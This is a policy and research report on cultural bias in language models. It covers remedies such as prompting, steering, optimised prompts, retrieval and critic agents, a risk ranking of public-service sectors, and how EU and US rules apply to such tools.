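Naming a user's country probably makes the model favour whatever its training text most often associates with that country, because if it knows nothing else about the user, it has no reason to choose anything less typical. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in a study of more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. When models played members of these cultures, their answers were generally closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they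 personally valued. The models' answers also varied too little. Among real people, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much on average as the cultures did (0.306 against 0.354).

A prompt can trigger the shift without naming a country. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, adding one word, such as the name of a local dish or currency, had much of the same effect. A passing mention of food could therefore change an answer on another subject.

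The researchers also tested steering, which changes the model's internal calculations instead of its prompt. They averaged the model's internal state over prompts with cultural context and over prompts without it, then added the difference while the model was writing:

h′ = h + α(m₁ − m₀)

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, m₁ and m₀ are the two averages, and α sets the strength of the change. Changing the state this way kept the stories varied and made them less stereotyped than naming the country did. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which most offices don't have when they buy a commercial service.

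### Letting a program write the prompt

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a program could improve on hand-written cultural prompts. One model proposes instructions, and the program tries each on the model that will use them. The program measures how far the answers fall from real countries on the survey map that Tao and colleagues used, and keeps the best instruction. The researchers optimised the instructions on 80% of the countries and tested them on the rest. The table gives the average distances, where lower is better.

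| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

With the best combination of optimisation method and model for proposing instructions, optimised prompts gave better results than the hand-written prompt for four of the five models. When a very small model proposed the instructions, the optimised prompts often did worse.

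The test used new countries but the same ten survey questions that the program had used for optimisation, so the prompts may have improved only how the models answer those questions. Eren and colleagues caution that a shorter distance on the map doesn't guarantee appropriate behaviour in conversation or document analysis.

### Why a survey average is a poor guide to one person

A model's answer can match a country's average exactly and still match nobody who lives there. If half the population rates obedience 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, a model that answers 5 matches the average but is three points away from every person.

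Knowing a person's own survey answers may not help much either. In a study by Yao and colleagues, participants filled in a questionnaire about their general values, then ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model matched the values people selected to the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes would make the questionnaire look less predictive than it is.

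People's priorities also changed with the subject. On average, they put conformity above self-direction in questions of law and rights, but put self-direction far above conformity in decisions about their own lives. A chatbot that had learned only that people in a user's country value conformity could give that user poor career advice.

### When the system has to guess the culture

Many users never state their culture, so a system that adapts to a user's culture has to guess it from a name, a language or phrasing. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that answers to different groups identified by the same kind of cue were more alike than answers to one group identified by different kinds of cue. Two people from the same culture could therefore get different answers because one signed her name and the other stated her nationality.

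Removing explicit mentions of nationality does not stop models from guessing based on stereotypes. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced stated nationalities with typical names in questions designed to reveal stereotypes, and GPT-4o's error rate was still 68% of its original level.

Whether to act on a guess depends on how likely it is to be right and what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the guess is right, g is the benefit of adapting correctly and c is the harm of adapting wrongly, adapting is worthwhile on average only if

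p > c / (g + c)

If rescheduling a patient's tablets around a fast helps a patient who is fasting but does three times as much harm to one who isn't, the system should be more than 75% sure that the patient is fasting before it suggests the change. A Muslim name can't make it that sure. Asking "Are you fasting?" can settle the matter, and it gives the model the relevant fact instead of a cultural label, which leaves less room for stereotypes. Clear information may still not be enough. In the CCBENCH test, GPT-5.2 often failed to follow patients' preferences even when it had a full list of them.

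### Local sources for retrieval

Retrieval can supply local facts that a model lacks. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared a Gemini model with and without web search. On questions about everyday life in Ethiopia, search raised accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%. For instance, the model correctly chose Ethiopian Coffee as the country's most popular sports team when it had search, instead of Real Madrid, its answer without search.

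A database that the researchers compiled from four cultural collections raised accuracy on Ethiopia to only 62.9%. The database lacked many local facts, and about a fifth of the entries in one collection and about a quarter in another concerned the United States.

Search improved the model's adaptation but also made it more likely to stereotype people based on irrelevant cues. In another test, questions described a person with a phrase such as "a fighter" and asked for the person's nationality. The correct answer was that it was impossible to know, but the model chose the stereotyped country significantly more often with search.

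Nine people from each of ten countries rated stories set in their country. Search and the database gave the model better facts, but neither made its stories seem significantly more culturally informed. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), however, readers rated English stories as more culturally relevant when the prompt included chains of related cultural facts, though results for stories in local languages were less consistent. Knowing how customs fit together may help a writer more than a list of facts.

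### Critic agents

A critic agent reviews a draft before anyone uses it. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) tested this on interview scripts that models wrote while playing a reporter in ten cultures. Another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider, who shares the interviewee's background, or an outsider, who asks about basic customs. In the original scripts, GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 0% of American interviews and 81% of those in Papua New Guinea.

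In the hierarchical version, one agent wrote the script, a second criticised it using fairness guidelines, and a third revised it. On average across five models, this reduced the variation between the ten cultures by 60% and the gap between the United States and the others by 63%.

The agents narrowed the gap by making the reporter an outsider almost everywhere. For GPT-4o, the outsider share rose to 66% in the United States and 93% in Papua New Guinea, and the average across the ten cultures rose from 55% to 85%. This more equal treatment is progress if every interviewee should get the same neutral questions. But if people in Papua New Guinea wanted a reporter who knew their country, the remedy made their interviews worse.

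The extra agents may not be worth the two steps they add. Putting the fairness guidelines in the original prompt, without those steps, reduced the two measures by an average of about 54% and 52%. Adding background from Wikipedia or Reddit did not help in a preliminary test, so a lack of knowledge about other cultures is probably not the main cause of the bias.

### Checking decisions with an ordinary program

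An office can also compare a model's decision with the result of a conventional program, such as one that looks up the registration deadline for a voter's state or applies a benefit's income limit to the figures in an application. If the results differ, a person examines the case. A rule that uses no cultural information will give the same result for both versions of a counterfactual pair if it receives the same facts. But it cannot detect that an earlier summary left out a fact. It also adapts only where someone has written an exception, so a dosing rule that assumes three daytime meals would repeat the error in the Ramadan example.

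The exam-prediction experiment by Wu and colleagues included a check of this kind, because the judge model was used only when another model's prediction differed from a statistical program's. The experiment varied the models' instructions but not the program, so it doesn't show how much bias the program prevented. But with Gemini, a biased judge seemed to do far more harm when the other models had the same bias, which suggests that a person, rather than another model, should settle disagreements.

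### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Effect on unwanted sensitivity | Effect on wanted adaptation | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | Not measured | Better in the larger SEA-LION model, mixed in the smaller one | Thousands of chip-hours, and possibly weaker safety |
| Naming a culture | Probably worse, since it encourages stereotypes | Usually better on surveys, but worse for France | Less varied answers |
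| Optimised prompts | Not measured | Closer to survey averages in four of five models | Many trial runs, and prompts that may suit only the survey |
| Web search | Worse on the stereotype test | Better on facts, but not on stories | A search for each request |
| Critic agents | Better, with more equal treatment of cultures | Worse if people want a reporter who knows their culture | Two extra model steps per draft |
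| Ordinary program | Should be better if the rule and its data are sound | Only where someone has written an exception | Writing and updating the rules |

All the measured results come from benchmarks or simulated tasks. AI Singapore has released its models for general use, but their scores also come from a benchmark. The closest example from a real service is the specialists' review of summaries in the British asylum trial, which was too small to compare nationalities.

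## Which sectors carry the greatest social risk

Every remedy costs money or staff time, so regulators and public offices have to decide where cultural bias could do the most damage. In principle, they could estimate the expected harm in each sector:

E = N × b × u × h

Here N is the number of people whose questions or cases reach a model, b is the share of outputs with a cultural error, u is the share of those errors that people act on, and h is the average harm when they do. No sector has reliable figures for all four. For example, nobody has published b for any nationality in the British asylum summaries. A comparison can therefore examine what would make a biased output more or less harmful in each sector, but not how often such outputs occur.

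### Six criteria

- **Severity** is the harm that one wrong decision can do to one person.
- **Reach** is the number of people the outputs affect.
- **Dependence** is how hard it is to get the information or the decision anywhere else.
- **Difficulty of contesting** is how hard it is to notice an error and have someone correct it.
- **Irreversibility** is how much of the harm remains after a correction.
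- **Sharing** is the extent to which many institutions or officials use the same model and so repeat the same error.

The first five criteria are close to those in Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Before the European Commission adds a use to the law's high-risk list, it must weigh the intensity of the harm, the number of people affected, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. Article 7's criteria also include a system's benefits and how widely people use it, but not whether an applicant would face the same model at every institution.

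### Scores for five sectors

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). "Measured" means a study or public record directly supports the score, and "inferred" means the score follows from how the service works.

| Criterion | News | Medicine | Asylum | Benefits | Social care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1, inferred | 3, inferred | 3, inferred | 2, inferred | 2, inferred |
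| Reach | 3, measured | 2, inferred | 1, inferred | 2, inferred | 1, inferred |
| Dependence | 1, inferred | 2, inferred | 3, inferred | 3, inferred | 3, inferred |
| Difficulty of contesting | 2, inferred | 2, measured | 3, measured | 2, inferred | 3, inferred |
| Irreversibility | 1, inferred | 3, inferred | 3, inferred | 2, inferred | 2, inferred |
| Sharing | 3, measured | unknown | 3, measured | unknown | unknown |

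News has the widest reach, since one person in ten in a 48-country survey used chatbots to get it. Many readers are also exposed to the same errors, because a few chatbots serve most of them, and all six in the BBC-based test did worst in Hindi. But one wrong figure seldom ruins anyone's life, and readers can turn to another outlet.

A wrong dose can cause permanent injury. Patients can sometimes get a second opinion, and doctors catch some errors, although doctors in one experiment gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the model contradicted it.

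An asylum claimant cannot take the claim to another office in the same country. If the claim is wrongly refused and the person is sent back to persecution, a later correction cannot undo the harm. In Britain, claimants do not see the summary of their interview, and caseworkers across the country use tools built on the same model. An appeal can prevent some wrongful removals, but the claimant must contest the refusal without knowing what the summary left out.

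Recital 58 of the AI Act describes people who need benefits or care as typically dependent on these services and vulnerable in relation to the authorities. Back payments can make up for a wrongly refused benefit, but not for an eviction in the meantime. A frail person or a child may be unable to challenge a decision about care.

Only five of the 30 entries are measured, and none of the five measures harm to a person.

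### How the weights change the order

A sector's overall score is a weighted average:

R = Σwᵢsᵢ

where sᵢ is the sector's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. The ranges in the table come from giving each unknown entry every value from 1 to 3. Where a row names a criterion, the others share the remaining weight equally.

| Weighting | News | Medicine | Asylum | Benefits | Social care |
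|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.83 | 2.17–2.50 | 2.67 | 2.00–2.33 | 2.00–2.33 |
| Half on reach | 2.30 | 2.10–2.30 | 2.00 | 2.00–2.20 | 1.60–1.80 |
| Half on dependence | 1.50 | 2.10–2.30 | 2.80 | 2.40–2.60 | 2.40–2.60 |
| 40% each on severity and reach | 1.95 | 2.40–2.50 | 2.20 | 2.00–2.10 | 1.65–1.75 |

News ranks first by the number of people affected. Asylum ranks first by how hard it is for people to opt out, followed by benefits and social care. Medicine ranks first in the last row, which suits a regulator mainly concerned with serious physical harm to many people. Refused claimants can also suffer physical harm, but there are far more patients than claimants.

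Asylum has the top score on every criterion except reach. It therefore ranks first or joint first for how badly a biased output could affect each person it reaches, however the other five criteria are weighted. When reach is included, medicine can overtake asylum only if reach has more weight than dependence and difficulty of contesting combined. For news to overtake asylum, reach would need more weight than severity, dependence and irreversibility combined, plus half the weight on difficulty of contesting.

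No weighting puts social care above asylum either, but that result is less certain because the scale for reach is coarse. Both sectors score 1 for reach, although many more people need care than seek asylum.

The disagreement over news is about values, so better data would not resolve it. People disagree about whether giving millions of readers a slightly distorted picture of the world is worse than a few hundred wrongful refusals. Evidence could change the other rankings. For example, if a survey showed that most hospitals used one supplier's model, medicine would move to the top of its range.

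A sector's high rank is a reason to look for bias there, but it doesn't show that bias exists. The asylum trial found no significant effect on outcomes for the one nationality it could test, and the large Dutch experiment on benefits and similar requests found no significant bias in summaries. If such results turn out to be wrong, the consequences are more serious for an office in a high-ranking sector.

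### When many institutions share one model

Suppose a qualified woman applies to five housing associations, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistakes about the same people, the chance is one in ten. The average number of wrongful rejections per qualified applicant is 0.5 in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on the same people, who are then rejected everywhere they apply. Real offices that share a model would fall between these two cases, because their instructions and files differ.

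Switching to another supplier helps only if its models make different mistakes. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six developers on 18 tendencies, such as deferring to authority or giving weak evidence equal weight. Each question was a short passage with blanks, and the model chose one of five options for the blank that mattered. On 14 tendencies, one end of the scale was clearly a fault. To see whether the same developers kept doing well or badly, Bosnjakovic ranked five of them on each of the 14 and calculated Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

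W = 12Σ(r̄ⱼ − r̄)² / (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of developers, r̄ⱼ is one developer's average rank, and r̄ is the average of all the ranks, which is 3. W is 1 if the order is identical every time and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average ranks ranged from 1.64 for Anthropic to 4.50 for Meta, which gives W = 0.53. An organisation that buys everything from one developer may therefore get the same faults in several products.

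The 14 rankings provide less evidence for this than 14 separate measures would. Two of them measured the same fault with the scale reversed, and several others measured forms of flattery or deference. Models from the same developer also differed from each other about as much as the developers' averages did. One small Llama model accounted for much of Meta's poor result.

On questions with no correct side, such as how to view economic inequality, Bosnjakovic found no consistent order (W = 0.29). But that comparison used only three tendencies, and statistical significance would have required a W of about 0.79, so the result cannot show that developers have no distinctive lean. None of the questions was designed to measure cultural values.

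The dilemmas in CCD-Bench are more informative about culture. Models from the same developer resembled each other, but all 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often. Five institutions with five different suppliers could therefore still share a cultural bias. Mixing models within one pipeline hasn't been proven to fix this either. Bosnjakovic points out that when Li, Gao and Wang combined two different models in a chain, the bias score still rose, at a rate between those of the two single-model chains.

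### Hiring, education and courts

Biased hiring decisions can do about as much harm as biased benefits decisions, but rejected applicants can usually apply to another employer. That protects them less if employers use the same model, and recruiters may not correct its bias. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants largely followed the AI's recommendations even when these favoured one racial group.

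In education, a single decision can affect a whole career, though students can often resit an exam or apply again. Besides comparing regions, AlDahoul and colleagues had models choose whether an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher or a tenured professor should receive material that all four wanted. Most models favoured the PhD candidate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the professor when the request was for a CV. The two small models' choices depended on the order of the options. An undergraduate could lose access to a dataset because of a preference that no university had adopted, or because of her place in a list. The experiment did not cover admissions or marking, which affect far more students.

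Courts can do the most severe harm of the three, but defendants normally have a lawyer, a reasoned judgment and a right of appeal. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked language models to judge hypothetical defendants from a short text each had supposedly written or spoken. The models convicted users of African American English, and sentenced them to death, more often than users of Standard American English. Dialect is a cultural cue, and it had no bearing on guilt. But the models are now old, no judge saw their answers, and a real case file would contain evidence that could outweigh the effect of dialect.

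### The European Union's high-risk list

The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, without ranking sectors, and requires their providers to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, list eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and justice and democratic processes. These areas include benefits, social care, hiring and courts. They do not include news, although a system intended to influence an election would be covered.

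Medical tools can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The law's list of essential services includes tools that prioritise patients in an emergency department or decide who qualifies for public healthcare. Other clinical tools can be classed as high-risk through a separate route for regulated products, including medical devices (HumanXAI, 2026). The law's classification is therefore closest to the weightings that favour severity and dependence over reach.

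The law and the evidence on pipelines differ more over which steps matter. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, classes a system that ranks applicants for social housing as high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. But it exempts a tool that translates applications for public assistance, because the Commission does not consider translation decisive. It also exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports.

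The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* likewise treats asylum systems that judge whether a claimant's story is plausible as high-risk, but exempts, as preparatory work, those that transcribe, translate or neutrally summarise the interview. A summary tool loses its exemption if it adds something the claimant did not say, assesses credibility or connects the statements to the law.

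The list of faults that disqualify a tool from exemption does not include omissions. Yet a fluent summary is most likely to disadvantage someone from an unfamiliar culture by leaving something out, such as the festival by which a claimant dated his arrest. The rule on the same page is stricter for tools that only file documents, which are exempt only if they omit nothing. The exemptions are reasonable if officials read the originals, but caseworkers in the British asylum system, which is outside EU law, do not have to check a summary against the transcript.

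The European Commission's draft guidelines treat several linked systems as one when together they materially influence a decision about a person, including when the systems are agents that pass work to each other. An office therefore could not avoid the rules by splitting a ranking pipeline into a translator, a summariser and a scorer. It might still avoid them if the pipeline stopped at the summary and a person did the ranking, although adding a human reviewer to a high-risk use does not by itself change its classification.

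None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, set these dates:

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| The eight listed areas | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the rules begin must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A benefits office that introduces a ranking tool in 2027 could use it for more than two years before the requirements apply, unless the tool's design changes significantly in the meantime.

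One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first relevant standard appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU mostly bought itself time and that the law still demands too much of high-risk systems. People subject to those systems could instead complain that they must wait longer for protection.

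The amending law does make some audits easier. European data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity and religion, which auditors may need to compare how a system treats different groups. Developers of high-risk systems already had a special legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has extended that basis to organisations that use these systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems, in exceptional cases where using the data is strictly necessary. An office with an exempt summary tool could therefore use such data to check the tool for bias in those cases, but the extension does not require it to.

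### American rules on clinical tools

The United States already has a narrower rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI, according to MWE's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Providers must also take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use these tools, as The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* describes.

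A federal court struck down only the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity on 22 October 2025. The Federal Register's June notice of the affected provisions (2026) does not include the section on decision tools, and the rest of the regulation remains in force.

The rule covers only some kinds of cultural bias. A tool that gave worse advice to patients of Pakistani origin could violate it. But the rule does not list religion as a protected characteristic, so a tool that told every fasting patient to take tablets at lunch would be harder to challenge, unless someone could show that this amounted to discrimination by national origin. The rule also prohibits unequal treatment more clearly than it requires adaptation, and this tool fails fasting patients by treating them the same as everyone else.

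### When the alternative is a biased person or no service

The strongest objection to ranking sectors by risk is that it compares AI with a perfect service, when many people have a biased one or none. In the survey of young Arab patients with diabetes, only about half had received advice on low blood sugar during Ramadan. In the immigration experiment, people were much less likely than GPT-4 to choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian applicant. Keeping a flawed model out of a clinic or an office could leave these patients and applicants worse off.

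Medicine offers the best evidence of how much people could gain from AI. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study the company published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These gaps are far larger than the few points AI models lost on exam benchmarks because of cultural details. An AI that did somewhat worse for some cultural groups could still do much better for them than a physician.

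Still, an average doesn't show who receives the gain. If a minority makes up 10% of patients, the average accuracy is

A = 0.9a₁ + 0.1a₂

where a₁ is the accuracy for the majority and a₂ the accuracy for the minority. An average of 83% could mean 83% for both groups. It could also mean about 88% for the majority and 36% for the minority. If physicians were right 36% of the time for both, the minority would gain nothing in the second case, yet the average would look just as impressive. These splits are invented, and nothing suggests that Microsoft's system is this unequal. They show why a hospital needs results for each group it serves before it can say that everyone benefits.

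A middle case is harder to judge. Suppose the AI is right 86% of the time for the majority and 56% for the minority, which again averages 83%. The gap between the groups has grown from zero to 30 percentage points, but minority patients get the right diagnosis far more often than before. Withdrawing the system would restore equality but make diagnoses less accurate for both groups. It would make more sense to keep it, tell doctors that it is less accurate for minority patients, and fix the cause.

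That reasoning doesn't apply to every sector. One patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another, but if there are only 50 flats, a household that a model wrongly moves up the list displaces someone else. A model that ranks households more accurately on average can therefore still leave a minority worse off than a less accurate human system did. Granting asylum to one claimant need not take a place from another, but an average improvement doesn't help someone wrongly refused because the summary left out a detail.

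Human bias varies from person to person. If a prejudiced official refuses an applicant, a fairer one may reverse the decision on appeal, but a model used at both stages may repeat its mistake. However, an auditor can test a model on thousands of counterfactual pairs, which is impossible with an official's past decisions, and can check whether a repair worked.

A fair evaluation would compare the AI with the service people would get without it. A clinic could use past cases with known diagnoses to compare its doctors' accuracy with and without the system, and report the results separately by language and cultural background. Where there is no doctor, the comparison should be with what patients do on their own, including doing nothing.
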